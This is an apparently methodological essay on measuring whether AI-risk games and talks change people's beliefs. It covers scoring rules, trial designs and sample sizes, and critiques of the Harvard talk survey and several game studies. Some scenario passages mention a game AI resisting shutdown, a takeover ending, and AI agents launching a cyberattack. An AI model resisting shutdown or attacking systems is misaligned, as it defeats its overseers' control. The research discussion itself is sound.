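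Players may struggle partly because true news uses the same techniques as false news. Reputable newspapers can be polarising, so a player who has learned to distrust polarising language will reject some accurate reports. An AI game could teach an equally unreliable cue, such as that anyone who predicts great benefits from AI must be reckless. Some researchers think people learn more from practising on many examples with feedback than from learning rules. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (*Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, 2023) randomly assigned people to such practice, to Bad News or to no training, and found that Bad News did not improve people's ability to tell true news from false. In the debriefing after an AI exercise, a facilitator could work through new cases with players and tell them which ones they had misjudged.

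### Forecasts that someone can score

Nobody can check a player's estimate for 2100 in time to evaluate a game, but a researcher can ask Dana, the hypothetical player, about events in the next six months. Will a named AI system pass a particular test by 30 June? Will a parliament vote on a bill to license AI companies? The Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, scores each answer:

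score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability Dana gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If she says 70%, she scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.25.

Players get their best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe. If Dana believes that an event has a 30% chance, her expected score from saying 30% is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 60% to please an anxious facilitator gives her 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30, which is worse. In general, if she believes q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q.

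This method doesn't work for forecasts of extinction, because anyone who calculates the scores will be alive to see that it hasn't happened. A person who said 0% will then get a perfect score of 0, one who said 1% will get 0.0001 and one who said 20% will get 0.04, even if 20% was the most reasonable estimate. People could in principle score forecasts of a permanent loss of control that left them alive, but they would have to wait decades, and they couldn't tell from one event whether 5% or 10% was the better estimate.

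A test that uses near-term questions also needs many of them. Suppose each event in a set has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 40%. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by only 0.01 on average, while luck makes the gap on a single question vary with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take roughly 340 unrelated questions for the average gap to reach two standard errors. Recruiting more players doesn't remove this problem, because the same surprises affect everyone who answers the same questions. A trial with 20 questions could detect only a big improvement in forecasting.

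Those 20 questions could still reveal a general tilt towards alarm. If players give 20 dramatic events an average probability of 55%, the comparison group gives them 35%, and five happen, the players have moved further from the actual rate of 25%. The list should also contain reassuring events, such as a system passing an independent safety review, for the same reason that a list of claims should contain good news. Even then, accurate forecasts about the next six months are only indirect evidence of good judgement about a catastrophe, which might depend on developments that have no near-term equivalent.

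### Choices with a cost

Players can say that AI risk matters without giving anything up. Similarly, the Go Viral! researchers asked people how willing they were to share each post, which measures only intention. A researcher can measure what participants will give up by handing each of them £5 to keep or donate.

The choice of charities affects what the result means. For example, the comparison group might give an average of £1.00 to an AI safety charity and £0.80 to a pandemic charity, while players give £1.40 and £0.50. Players would then be giving £0.40 more to AI safety but only £0.10 more in total, because they give £0.30 less to the pandemic charity. Whether people welcome that shift will depend on which risk they think is greater. People may also donate to please the organisers, so a separate company should handle the money and keep individual choices private.

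Donations show how strongly players care, but not whether they have judged well. Measuring what players choose to read comes closer to testing their judgment. After the game, the researcher could offer four ten-minute articles, two arguing that AI is a serious danger and two arguing that it isn't, and record which ones players open and how long they read. Players who have become more curious should read more from both sides. If they only read more of the alarming articles, the game may have raised their interest without making them more willing to test their new opinion. Players do have to give up time to read, but not much, and some of the most engaged may have read all four articles already.

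### Changing the ending

In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, players had no reason to revise their estimates after an ending that was equally likely in a dangerous world and a safe one. To test whether real players leave their estimates unchanged after such an ending, researchers can randomly assign them to different versions of the same game.

In one possible design, software picks a takeover or a peaceful ending at random, whatever the player does, and tells the player so beforehand. It also varies whether the game gives a reason for the danger. In half the games, players discover the AI's reason for avoiding a shutdown. In the other half, it resists and nobody explains why. With 100 players in each of the four groups, the average risk estimates might be:

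| | Takeover ending | Peaceful ending |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | 18% | 12% |
| No reason given | 16% | 10% |

The ending makes a difference of six percentage points and the reason makes a difference of two. Each comparison is between two groups of 200 people, so with an SD of 20 points the standard error is 2. The effect of the ending is therefore fairly clear, but the effect of the reason could be zero. These players mostly responded to the ending, although they knew it had been chosen at random.

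If the reason had a large effect and the ending had none, that would be better news for the designers, but players might accept any reason at all. To test this, a fifth group could hear a bad reason, such as that every AI secretly hates the people who built it. If the bad reason raises estimates as much as the good one, players aren't judging the quality of the reasons. The versions should be equally long and vivid, since a takeover scene with music and explosions might hold people's attention better than a treaty signing.

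Researchers can vary the designers' assumptions in the same way, for instance by making safety tests catch 90% of dangerous systems in one version and 30% in another. Players of the two versions should give different answers about what would happen in the game. They should also change their estimates for the real world only if someone has given them evidence about real safety tests.

A dice roll helps set the AI's values in the *AI 2027* exercise. If the organisers recorded every roll and surveyed players afterwards, they would have a small randomised experiment with almost no extra work. But everyone at a table shares the same roll, so 20 sessions of 12 people provide 20 random assignments, not 240. The roll also affects the whole session, so the organisers couldn't separate the effect of the ending from the effect of everything that led up to it.

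### Advocacy and accuracy

Some designers will see little need for these tests, because they openly want players to worry more. The case for open advocacy starts from the belief that the danger is large, time is short and most people have never heard the argument. On this view, a persuasive game is like a film about drink-driving, which isn't expected to give equal time to drivers who got home safely. A project that says it wants to raise society's p(doom) isn't deceiving its players. AI companies constantly advertise the benefits of their products, so a one-sided game may leave people with a more balanced picture. Waiting for experts to agree also carries risks. Field compares scepticism about AI safety with the scepticism about climate science that delayed policy, and thinks the consequences could be catastrophic.

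Field also warns that undue alarmism could do damage, and opponents of one-sided games emphasize this risk. Drink-driving films are based on counted deaths, whereas a game about AI takeover presents as fact a premise that many experts reject. Players are less likely to notice that premise in a game's rules than in an essay. If a takeover ending persuades people regardless of the evidence, an AI company can make an equally persuasive game with a happy ending, and the public will believe whoever has the larger budget. Players who later hear a strong objection for the first time may also feel tricked and start to doubt even the sound parts of the argument.

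Persuasion can also have side effects. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite campaigns that described mental illness as a biological disease. People blamed patients less, as the campaigners had hoped, but also became more likely to think that patients couldn't recover, which may affect whether employers hire them. A game about AI takeover might similarly persuade players that catastrophe is likely and can't be prevented, or make them less willing to use a helpful medical AI system. An evaluator can ask players about both effects.

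An experiment can't settle whether it is right to frighten people for a good cause, but it could test what one-sided games do, which the two sides also dispute. Researchers could randomly assign players to a one-sided game or a version that includes the strongest objections, then measure how well players tell true alarming claims from false ones and how well they explain the view they reject. A few weeks later, all players would read a good case against AI risk, learn who made the game and why, then estimate the risk again and rate how much they trust the makers.

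Including objections might weaken a game's effect at first, since estimates of the risk fell in the round of the AI Impacts poll that listed counterarguments. But inoculation theory, the idea behind Bad News, holds that people who have seen a weakened argument against their view resist stronger attacks on it later. If that holds here, players of the two-sided game would finish with lower estimates than players of the one-sided game but keep more of the change after reading the opposing case, which would give advocates a practical reason to be fair. If the one-sided game produces more lasting worry without making players believe more baseless claims, its critics would have to rely on the moral objection. If it also makes players believe more baseless claims, advocates would have to say how many false beliefs they are willing to spread for the added worry.

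## From before-and-after surveys to randomised trials

Few organisers have the time or money for experiments like these. Most can manage only a before-and-after survey of the same people, with no comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is a detailed example from March 2026. It covers a talk and discussion rather than a game, but anyone who surveys players before and after a game will run into the same problems.

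### The Harvard audience

About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. An anonymous survey was answered by 129 people before the event and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares, who analysed the results themselves, could match 89 people across the two surveys.

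The analysis counted each of the survey's seven answer ranges as its midpoint. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer twice. The paper also reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but with these ranges a median near the middle can only stay the same or change by 20 points.

Random error can't explain the rise. If each of the 35 people who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as lopsided as 29 to 6 would occur about once in 8,600 tries. Kestin and Soares express this as a likelihood ratio, comparing the hypothesis that 29 in 35 movers go up with the hypothesis that half do:

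(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

A ratio that large shows that answers shifted mostly in one direction, but not why they shifted. An audience that raised its answers out of politeness would produce the same ratio.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
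| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts were better placed to engage with the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. That may be so, but only two experts changed their views. If each was equally likely to move up or down, both would move down by chance one time in four. The paper describes the evidence for a downward trend as weak.

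The rest of the gradient is harder to dismiss, but the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People shaken by the talk might have decided that they had known very little beforehand, while those who were unmoved might have felt that they had heard it all before. Being persuaded would then lead people to report less familiarity, and the table would look much the same. Adding the question to the first survey would easily have ruled this out.

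Soares co-wrote the paper about his own talk, and he has an obvious interest in the finding that the talk changes minds. That doesn't prove the finding is wrong, and the paper lists many of its own weaknesses, including social pressure on the audience. But readers would have more reason to trust the same result from an outside analyst.

### Does growing confidence mean real updating?

The audience's mean confidence in their risk estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to gain more confidence (a correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had really updated their beliefs, because the audience felt surer of their new answers rather than more confused.

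But real updating can also make a person less sure. Dana, the hypothetical player who starts with an estimate of 5%, might be fairly confident in it because she trusts engineers to catch a misaligned system in testing. If she learns that the tests are unreliable, she could sensibly go to 15% and feel less certain, since she doesn't know how unreliable they are. But someone who has listened to a fluent speaker for an hour may feel surer whether or not the arguments were good.

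Rising confidence is evidence of updating only if it is more common among people who have updated than among people who haven't. Suppose 40% of real updaters report more confidence, and so do 35% of those who are only being polite. The likelihood ratio is then 40 ÷ 35, or about 1.14, which would raise an evaluator's probability that a player had really updated from 50% to 53%. Nobody knows the true percentages, but confidence also rose at Harvard among people whose estimates stayed the same.

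The misinformation game Bad News gives another reason for doubt. In *Good News about Bad News*, the trial that used Tetris as its comparison, players became more confident in their judgements of headlines, but the later reanalysis found no clear improvement in their ability to tell true from false. A researcher could test the Harvard interpretation directly by giving a random half of an audience a bad argument for the same conclusion. If that half's confidence rises as much as the other half's, then a rise in confidence is weak evidence of sound updating.

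### Other explanations for a rise

Only about an hour passed between the two Harvard surveys, so outside news is unlikely to explain any change in answers. News would be harder to rule out for a game with questionnaires on Monday and Friday. But some of the audience may have changed their answers to please Soares, who had just made his case in the same room. The first survey may also have influenced answers to the second (a testing effect).

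The results may not apply to other audiences, because these people had chosen to attend an evening about a book with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who go out on a weekday evening to hear an argument may also be readier than others to accept it, so the same talk could have a smaller effect on a class that has to attend.

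Drop-out is a further difficulty, because 40 people answered the first survey and not the second. Some may have left early, unimpressed. Their later opinions are unknown, but an evaluator can calculate how much they might matter. If none of the 40 changed their estimates, the mean rise among everyone who answered beforehand was

(89 × 6.4 + 40 × 0) ÷ 129 ≈ 4.4 percentage points.

The rise would disappear only if the 40 who dropped out had lowered their estimates by an average of about 14 points. That seems unlikely, since few of the other participants lowered theirs at all during the hour. So drop-out probably didn't create the Harvard result, though it may have inflated it by a third or more.

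Organisers who can't form a comparison group can at least include a question that the event shouldn't affect. A 2023 *Correction* to *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* describes an experiment in which 1,216 people rated seven misleading posts before and after playing Bad News. Six used manipulation techniques that the game teaches, and the other was about coronavirus. Average trust in the seven posts fell by 0.32 SD, while trust in the coronavirus post fell by only 0.06 SD, which suggests that players hadn't simply become more negative about everything. But players trusted that post least to begin with, so their ratings of it had less room to fall. The question about nuclear war in the specimen set could serve the same purpose for an AI game if people's first answers to it and to the AI question are similar.

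### Choosing a comparison group

When more people want to play than there are seats, organisers can draw lots. The winners play now, and the others join a waiting list, answer the same questionnaires on the same days and play later. The promise of a place gives those waiting a reason to keep answering, and everyone eventually gets to play. However, they know the session will be about AI, and some may read about it while they wait. They also stop being a comparison group once they play, so the wait has to last as long as the researchers want to follow the first group.

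A waiting list shows whether the game does more than no game. Players also get several hours of company, a facilitator's attention and strong hints about what the organisers believe, and a game about anything might make people gloomier for an evening. To find out what the AI content or the act of playing adds, researchers need an active control, a comparison group that spends similar time on another activity. With invented averages, a trial in which players finish with an estimate of 18% might look like this:

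| Comparison group | Average estimate | Players' lead | What might explain the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 12% | 6 points | Anything about the evening |
| A game of equal length on another subject | 13% | 5 points | The content about AI, and hints about what to think of it |
| Reading the same content | 16% | 2 points | Playing instead of reading |

The organisers could truthfully call any of these leads "the effect of the game". A campaigner deciding whether to hold the event needs the comparison with the waiting list, while a funder choosing between a game and a pamphlet should look at the 2-point lead.

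Someone who plays Tetris in a study about fake news may guess that she is in the comparison group. She would be less likely to guess this if she played a role-play about a flood, with the same facilitator and an equally grim ending. The reading group is difficult to match because the content of a game depends on what players do. One solution is to pair each reader with a player and give the reader a written account of that player's session, so that both meet the same events in the same order but only the player makes decisions. Readers will finish sooner, so researchers might add discussion questions to fill the time, although the questions could have their own effect.

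### Does asking first change the result?

A randomised trial can do without the first questionnaire, since random assignment already makes the groups alike on average. Researchers usually want one because it makes the estimate more precise. To check whether it also changes how people respond, they can use a Solomon four-group design, which randomly assigns both the game and the first questionnaire. *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* used the same four groups to evaluate lessons for student nurses. In a trial of a game, the average estimates at the end might be:

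| | Played | Didn't play |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first questionnaire | 20% | 13% |
| Didn't answer it | 17% | 12% |

Among people who didn't play, answering the questionnaire added 1 point. The game's effect was 20 − 13 = 7 points for people who had answered it and 17 − 12 = 5 points for people who hadn't. The questionnaire therefore seems to have strengthened the game's effect by 2 points, perhaps by alerting players to the subject.

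That figure is very uncertain. With 100 people in each group and an SD of 20 points, its standard error is 20 × √(4/100) = 4 points. The game's average effect across both rows, 6 points, has a standard error of 2 points. The researchers would need four times as many people to measure the questionnaire's influence as precisely as the game's effect.

In 2021 the designers of Bad News published a test of the game using a three-group version of this design, which leaves out the people who neither answer the first questionnaire nor play. Their two online studies had 2,159 participants in total. They found no sign that the first questionnaire changed the game's effect, although the results depended somewhat on which posts people rated. This is encouraging, but most people are used to judging headlines. Asking them for the chance of human extinction may raise a question they hadn't considered, and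 so do more to change how they play.

To test whether taking a pretest affects later answers, researchers have to assign the pretest at random. *The role of gamification in sustainable teacher education* (2026), a study of gamified lessons for trainee teachers, found no effect of the pretest, but which students took it was linked to their degree programme, so a difference between programmes could have hidden an effect. *Awareness, Understanding and HIV Stigma in Response to Undetectable = Untransmittable Messages* randomised both the pretest and the wording of a health message. An AI-risk project could use the same design to compare two endings, even if it had too few participants to include a group that doesn't play.

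Political scientists have run larger tests of asking participants the same question twice. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once, but with much greater precision. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated four of those studies and added two others, using 13,163 American adults. They found that asking twice did shrink the measured effects, by about 20% on average.

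The gain in precision usually outweighed the drawbacks. Asking twice roughly halved the standard error across all the experiments. In those that gave each person only one version of the treatment, as a trial of a game would, it cut the standard error by between 31% and 48%. Jordan and colleagues had expected more distortion when the two questions came close together in the survey, but the spacing made little difference. The later version of their study, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, still recommends the design for many purposes.

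The shrinkage may occur because people remember their first answer and try to stick to it, but many don't remember it. Among participants whose answers changed, half said their views had stayed the same and another 11% reported the opposite of the actual change.

An alternative that looks cheaper is to give everyone both treatments. Half the participants play the game and then read the essay, the other half do the reverse, and everyone answers after each treatment. But the game can still affect the answers people give after reading the essay. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the combined result from both rounds is off by half of any difference in what carries over from the first treatment. Suppose playing raises estimates by 2 points more than reading does, and that this increase persists when people who played first answer after the essay, while reading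 first has no lasting effect. The combined result will be 2 − 1 = 1 point, half the true difference.

Researchers often test for carry-over and combine the rounds if the test finds none. Liu and Zhang show that under mild conditions this test is less likely to detect carry-over than the first round alone is to detect the treatment's effect, so finding none is weak evidence that it is absent. They support the design when researchers have good reason to think carry-over is equal in both directions. That assumption would be hard to justify for a four-hour exercise meant to leave a lasting impression.

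### How many players a trial needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For an effect of d standard deviations, the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, which is 4 percentage points if the SD is 20, requires 392 people in each group. Halving the effect to 0.1 SD quadruples that number to about 1,600.

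Earlier answers reduce the requirement because they explain much of why people's later answers differ. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of r, researchers who adjust for the first set need

n × (1 − r²) = 400 × (1 − 0.7²) = 204

people in each group when r is 0.7. The shrinkage that Jordan and colleagues found would use up some of this saving. If asking first reduces a true effect of 0.20 SD to a measured 0.16, the number rises again to about 319, which is still fewer than 400.

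Asking only once is more accurate in a very large browser trial, because recruiting more people reduces random error but not the shrinkage from asking twice. With 400 people in each group, asking once gives an expected squared error of about 0.0050 (the standard error squared). Asking twice makes the standard error 41% smaller but adds the squared shrinkage, for a total of 0.04² + 0.042² ≈ 0.0034. With 4,000 people in each group, the expected squared error is about 0.0005 for asking once and 0.0018 for asking twice. The two methods are equally accurate at about 800 people per group.

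An opening questionnaire can also drive people away. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gains in precision assume the sample stays the same size. With a correlation of 0.7, the questionnaire would have to drive away about half of a browser game's visitors to cancel out the gain in precision. But even a much smaller loss might leave a sample of people who are unusually patient or interested in AI.

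Group games need more participants because people at the same table influence one another. If a persuasive player sits at one table, all 12 people there may leave with higher estimates, and they are then not 12 independent pieces of evidence. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in answers that lies between tables. For tables of m people, researchers multiply the sample by

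1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation.

With 12 people at a table and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55, so each group needs about 316 people instead of 204, or 27 tables. RAND took about a year to run its policy game 52 times. At that pace, 27 tables would take roughly six months, and a comparison group that also met at tables would need another 27.

The intraclass correlation of 0.05 is an assumption (strictly, about the variation that remains after adjusting for earlier answers). Long discussions could easily push it higher, and at 0.15 each group would need 46 tables. Adding players to each table is a poor substitute for adding tables, because ten tables with a correlation of 0.05 can never provide more information than 200 independent people, however many players sit at each one. Teams that run tabletop exercises could help one another by publishing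 the correlations they observe, which takes little extra work once the survey exists.

### Players who quit

People leave a game for reasons that are often connected with what they believe, and in a randomised trial this can create an effect out of nothing. Imagine that 1,000 people, half of them sceptics with estimates of 5% and half worried people with estimates of 20%, take part in a trial of a browser game that changes nobody's mind. Chance puts 250 of each kind in each group. The game bores 200 of the sceptics, who close the window, while only 50 sceptics abandon the essay that the comparison group reads. If the researchers question only those who finish, the averages are:

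players: (50 × 5% + 250 × 20%) ÷ 300 = 17.5%

readers: (200 × 5% + 250 × 20%) ÷ 450 = 13.3%.

The game appears to have raised estimates by more than 4 points.

Researchers can correct this by surveying everyone assigned to each group, including those who quit, and comparing the groups as originally assigned. This is an intention-to-treat analysis. In the example, both averages would be 12.5% and the false effect would disappear. Researchers need a way to reach people outside the game, so they should collect contact details before the game starts and pay participants for answering the survey, whether or not they finish playing.

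This comparison measures the effect of offering the game, which matters to someone deciding whether to publish a link. A designer may also want to know how the game affects people who finish it. If 60% of the people offered the game finish it, and the offer raises the whole group's average by 3 points, the average effect on finishers is 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points. This assumes that the game had no effect on those who quit and that nobody in the comparison group played it. A player who quit because the opening scene frightened her would violate the first assumption.

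Some people won't answer the survey however much the researchers pay. Reports should give the number of people missing from each group and show how much the result depends on those people, as in the calculation for the 40 people at Harvard. Tabletop organisers should also recruit spare players, because a 20% drop-out rate would raise the number of tables needed from 27 to 33.

### Fixing the plan in advance

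Preregistration means publishing the choice of main outcome, the sample size and the analysis plan before collecting data. It guards against picking a measure afterwards because it shows an effect, a risk that grows with the number of outcomes. If researchers test ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the game affects none of them, they still have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one "significant" effect.

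Smaller choices can matter too. In the Harvard paper, Kestin and Soares tested whether estimates had gone up for most levels of familiarity, but for experts they tested whether estimates had gone down. Testing in one direction halves the p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect. They may have predicted that experts' estimates would fall, but without a published plan, a reader can't tell whether they chose the direction before or after seeing the answers. The choice makes little difference here because the result for experts was not significant anyway.

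Jordan and colleagues preregistered their prediction that asking twice would not distort the results, so readers can see that their finding that it did went against what they expected. They also reported departing from the plan for one analysis, which preregistration allows as long as researchers disclose the change. Designers of AI-risk games often hope for a particular answer, so the plan for testing such a game should also name someone outside the team to run the analysis.

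### Following both groups for months

A designer who wants a game to affect votes or careers needs its effect to last beyond the evening. Researchers can question players again after four weeks and three months, but they have to question the comparison group as well. Suppose a trial takes place in June 2026, and in July AI agents break into a company's computers and dominate the news for a week. The average estimates might be:

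| | Before the game | Just after | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 12% | 18% | 21% |
| Comparison group | 12% | 12% | 19% |

The game's effect was 6 points in June and 2 in September. Players' estimates rose from 12% to 21%, but most of that rise also occurred among people who never played. If the organisers followed only the players, they might conclude that the game's influence had grown over the summer.

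The incident may have taught the comparison group what players had already learned from the game, so players haven't necessarily forgotten it. In that case, the game brought the change forward by a month. Researchers can explore this by asking people why they gave their answers and testing their understanding at each stage. If players can still explain why a system might resist a shutdown and the comparison group only remembers the headlines, players learned something from the game that the comparison group didn't learn from the news.

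Little is known about how quickly such effects fade. The closest evidence comes from the game Bad News. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports that its effects were detectable up to 13 weeks later when players received regular reminders or "booster shots". Those players had help remembering, and the effects were on spotting manipulation rather than on beliefs about AI. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) tested a five-minute version of the game as a booster, in which players picked three techniques to revise and used them in a new scenario. If memory matters this much, the effects of a single evening's play with no follow-up could fade well before three months.

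Repeated follow-up questions about AI catastrophe may remind participants of the game, and ordinary players don't get these reminders. To check for this, researchers could randomly choose half of each group to survey at four weeks and at three months, and survey the other half only at three months. If the game's effect lasts to three months only among people surveyed twice, the earlier survey probably helped it last.

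The sample also has to be large enough to detect the effect that remains at follow-up. A trial with 400 people in each group can usually detect an effect of 0.2 SD right after the game. If half of that effect has faded by the three-month survey, detecting the rest takes about 1,600 respondents in each group. A team that can't recruit that many should publish the confidence interval. With 400 respondents per group, it extends about 0.14 SD either side of the estimate, so a measured effect of 0.1 SD would be compatible with the effect having vanished and with it not having faded at all.

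## What studies of AI and climate games have found

Nobody appears to have published a trial of an AI-risk game that meets these standards, or even a before-and-after survey of how one affected players' beliefs about catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is the nearest survey, but it covered a talk rather than a game. The published evidence on AI-risk games is mostly facilitators' observations and notetakers' records. Researchers have questioned players before and after games about AI bias, and have studied climate games with far more people.

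### What facilitators and notetakers recorded

The fullest account of an AI-risk game is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, which covers 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Based on the usual session sizes, roughly 400 to 750 people played. But the paper's evidence comes from three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. Each listed his answers to three questions, such as which storylines kept recurring, and a colleague who hadn't run any sessions then led a discussion to group the answers. To help them remember, the facilitators had forms they had filled in after 17 of the sessions.

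In these games, no team delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every session and many players already knew about AI safety. Games tended to go better when rival states coordinated, or when players paused development before anyone had built AGI. Teams often stole one another's AI systems or research secrets, and the victims often found out only near the end of the game.

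We can't infer from these findings what the players believed. A player who releases a risky system in the last round loses only a game if it goes wrong, and might win if it doesn't, so she could release it and still think that a real company would wait.

The facilitators say that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible", which they hadn't expected at the start. They think the game made it normal to discuss transformative AI in professional settings, where people might otherwise find the subject too speculative, and taught players to be humble about their own plans. They describe these as impressions from dealing with players during and immediately after the sessions. Their forms covered who took part, the main events and eleven themes such as espionage and agreements between states, but they seem to have judged changes in belief from memory, in some cases of sessions held almost four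 years earlier.

The facilitators observed that players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and algorithmic bias in early rounds and about catastrophic risks in later ones. They take this as a sign that the game broadens players' perspectives. But the AI in the game becomes more powerful over time, so a player acting as a minister has more reason to talk about catastrophe near the end, whatever she thinks about real AI. Asking players about real AI before and after the session would help distinguish changes in belief from role-play.

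The facilitators also report that players arrived fairly confident in their views about AI progress and came to appreciate how uncertain it is. At Harvard, by contrast, Kestin and Soares counted a rise in confidence as a good sign. Researchers who ask players about confidence should therefore say beforehand whether it should rise or fall, and why.

A better study of Intelligence Rising may exist, but none seems to have appeared by October 2026. CSER says in an undated announcement that papers drawing on its surveys of players will appear "shortly". A 2024 preprint of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* credited the evaluation to forthcoming work by Mani and colleagues, and the journal version, published in February 2025, says results from surveys and interviews will follow "in due course".

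If the results are published, they will depend heavily on who answered. In at least 25 of the 43 sessions, most players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. Five sessions, some of which may be among those 25, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and care about AI risk. At Harvard, the people who said they knew the arguments best changed their estimates least. A survey of Intelligence Rising players might therefore show little change even if the game would have a large effect on people new to the subject.

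Smith and colleagues describe four sessions of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, with 50 participants in total. Notetakers wrote down the discussions, and analysts then searched the notes for the judgements that players struggled with and the plans and tools they wished they had.

In the first half of the scenario, nobody knows who launched the cyberattack. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war. They said that if terrorists were responsible, the United States might want China in a broad coalition against them, and that if a rogue AI was responsible, the two countries would have to cooperate quickly to lock down their networks. Because these responses conflict, players in all four sessions wanted the government to get better at tracing such attacks.

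That is useful to a government making plans, but it doesn't tell us how likely the players think a rogue AI is. In the second half of the scenario, players learn that AI agents carried out the attack, and they advise the president on that assumption. A player who puts the real probability of a rogue AI at one in a million could still recommend fitting robots with shutdown switches. At the end, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their earlier advice, but this is still a question about the fictional crisis. RAND could easily ask players to estimate the real risk before and after each session, and since it runs the same scenario with many groups, it would soon have many answers.

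### Games about AI bias

Researchers have done more measurement on games about nearer harms, especially algorithmic bias, the tendency of some AI systems to treat certain groups unfairly. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Exploring algorithmic bias through games*, Li (2025) tested Echoes of Algorithm, a game in which the player is a journalist investigating discrimination in hiring. Forty-two students answered questions about bias and fairness before and after playing. Li reports that afterwards they understood concepts such as historical bias significantly better and were more sensitive to the ways an algorithm could be unfair.

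A group of 42 students is large enough for a before-and-after study. If their earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.7, the average change has a standard error of about 0.12 standard deviations (SD), and the study has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of a third of an SD. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem, especially because the opening questionnaire may itself have alerted students to ideas such as historical bias.

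Li also concludes that players became more willing to question and challenge biased AI decisions. But students answered questions about their intentions only after the game, so their answers can't show that their willingness increased.

*Thinking Like a Scientist*, a controlled study of a related subject, gives some idea of how much scores rise without teaching. One task asked people to propose solutions to a problem about diversity. The average score rose from 0.65 to 0.86 among people who used the explainer and from 0.69 to 0.72 in the basic control group. Without a control group, the estimated effect of the explainer would have been 0.21 points. Subtracting the control group's gain of 0.03 gives a better estimate of 0.18. If people in Li's study improved as little from answering twice, most of their gain in understanding was probably real. This comparison is tentative because the two studies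 used different questions and different people.

*Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (Solyst, Nakigozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of two classroom games with 16 girls aged 13 to 18 at a summer workshop. In Diversity Duel, two pairs compete to produce the more diverse picture of a group such as construction workers. Each pair gets 45 seconds to write a prompt of at most six words for an AI image generator, and all four players then vote on the results. The word limit drops to five in the next round and four in the last, so players have to find out which words make the most difference.

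Secret Agent is a bluffing game in which four players take turns adding two words to a shared prompt. One of them, the agent, is chosen at random and secretly tries to make the resulting picture less diverse. Another group judges the picture, and the players then vote on who the agent was.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity Duel: "these are good images" | 10 | 5 |
| Diversity Duel: these are not good images | 1 | 7 |
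| Secret Agent: disagreed that "bias in AI is not harmful" | 7 | 13 |
| Secret Agent: neutral | 9 | 2 |

These are big shifts for 16 people, but in the Diversity Duel study the girls judged pictures of doctors and nurses before the game, and of executives and their assistants afterwards. Their answers may have changed because the second set was more stereotyped. Giving half the girls the sets in the opposite order, as researchers did with the headlines for Bad News, would have controlled for this difference.

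The word "good" also seems to have meant something different after the game. One girl at first approved of the images because they looked realistic. After the game she still thought the quality was good, but objected that each prompt had produced only one gender. She had noticed something she missed before, which was the aim of the game, but she might also have worked out what the researchers meant by "good". Asking "what, if anything, is wrong with these images?" before and after the game would make the comparison fairer, though even that wording suggests that something is wrong.

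Solyst and colleagues judged from the girls' questionnaires that eight understood bias better after Diversity Duel, six hadn't changed and two understood it worse. If each of the ten who changed had been equally likely to improve or get worse, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. The girls who improved averaged 16.9 years old, and those who stayed the same averaged 13.3. The researchers suggest that older girls may be better at abstract reasoning. In Secret Agent the pattern was reversed, and they suggest that the older girls already knew the answers. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results, and a few girls could have produced either pattern.

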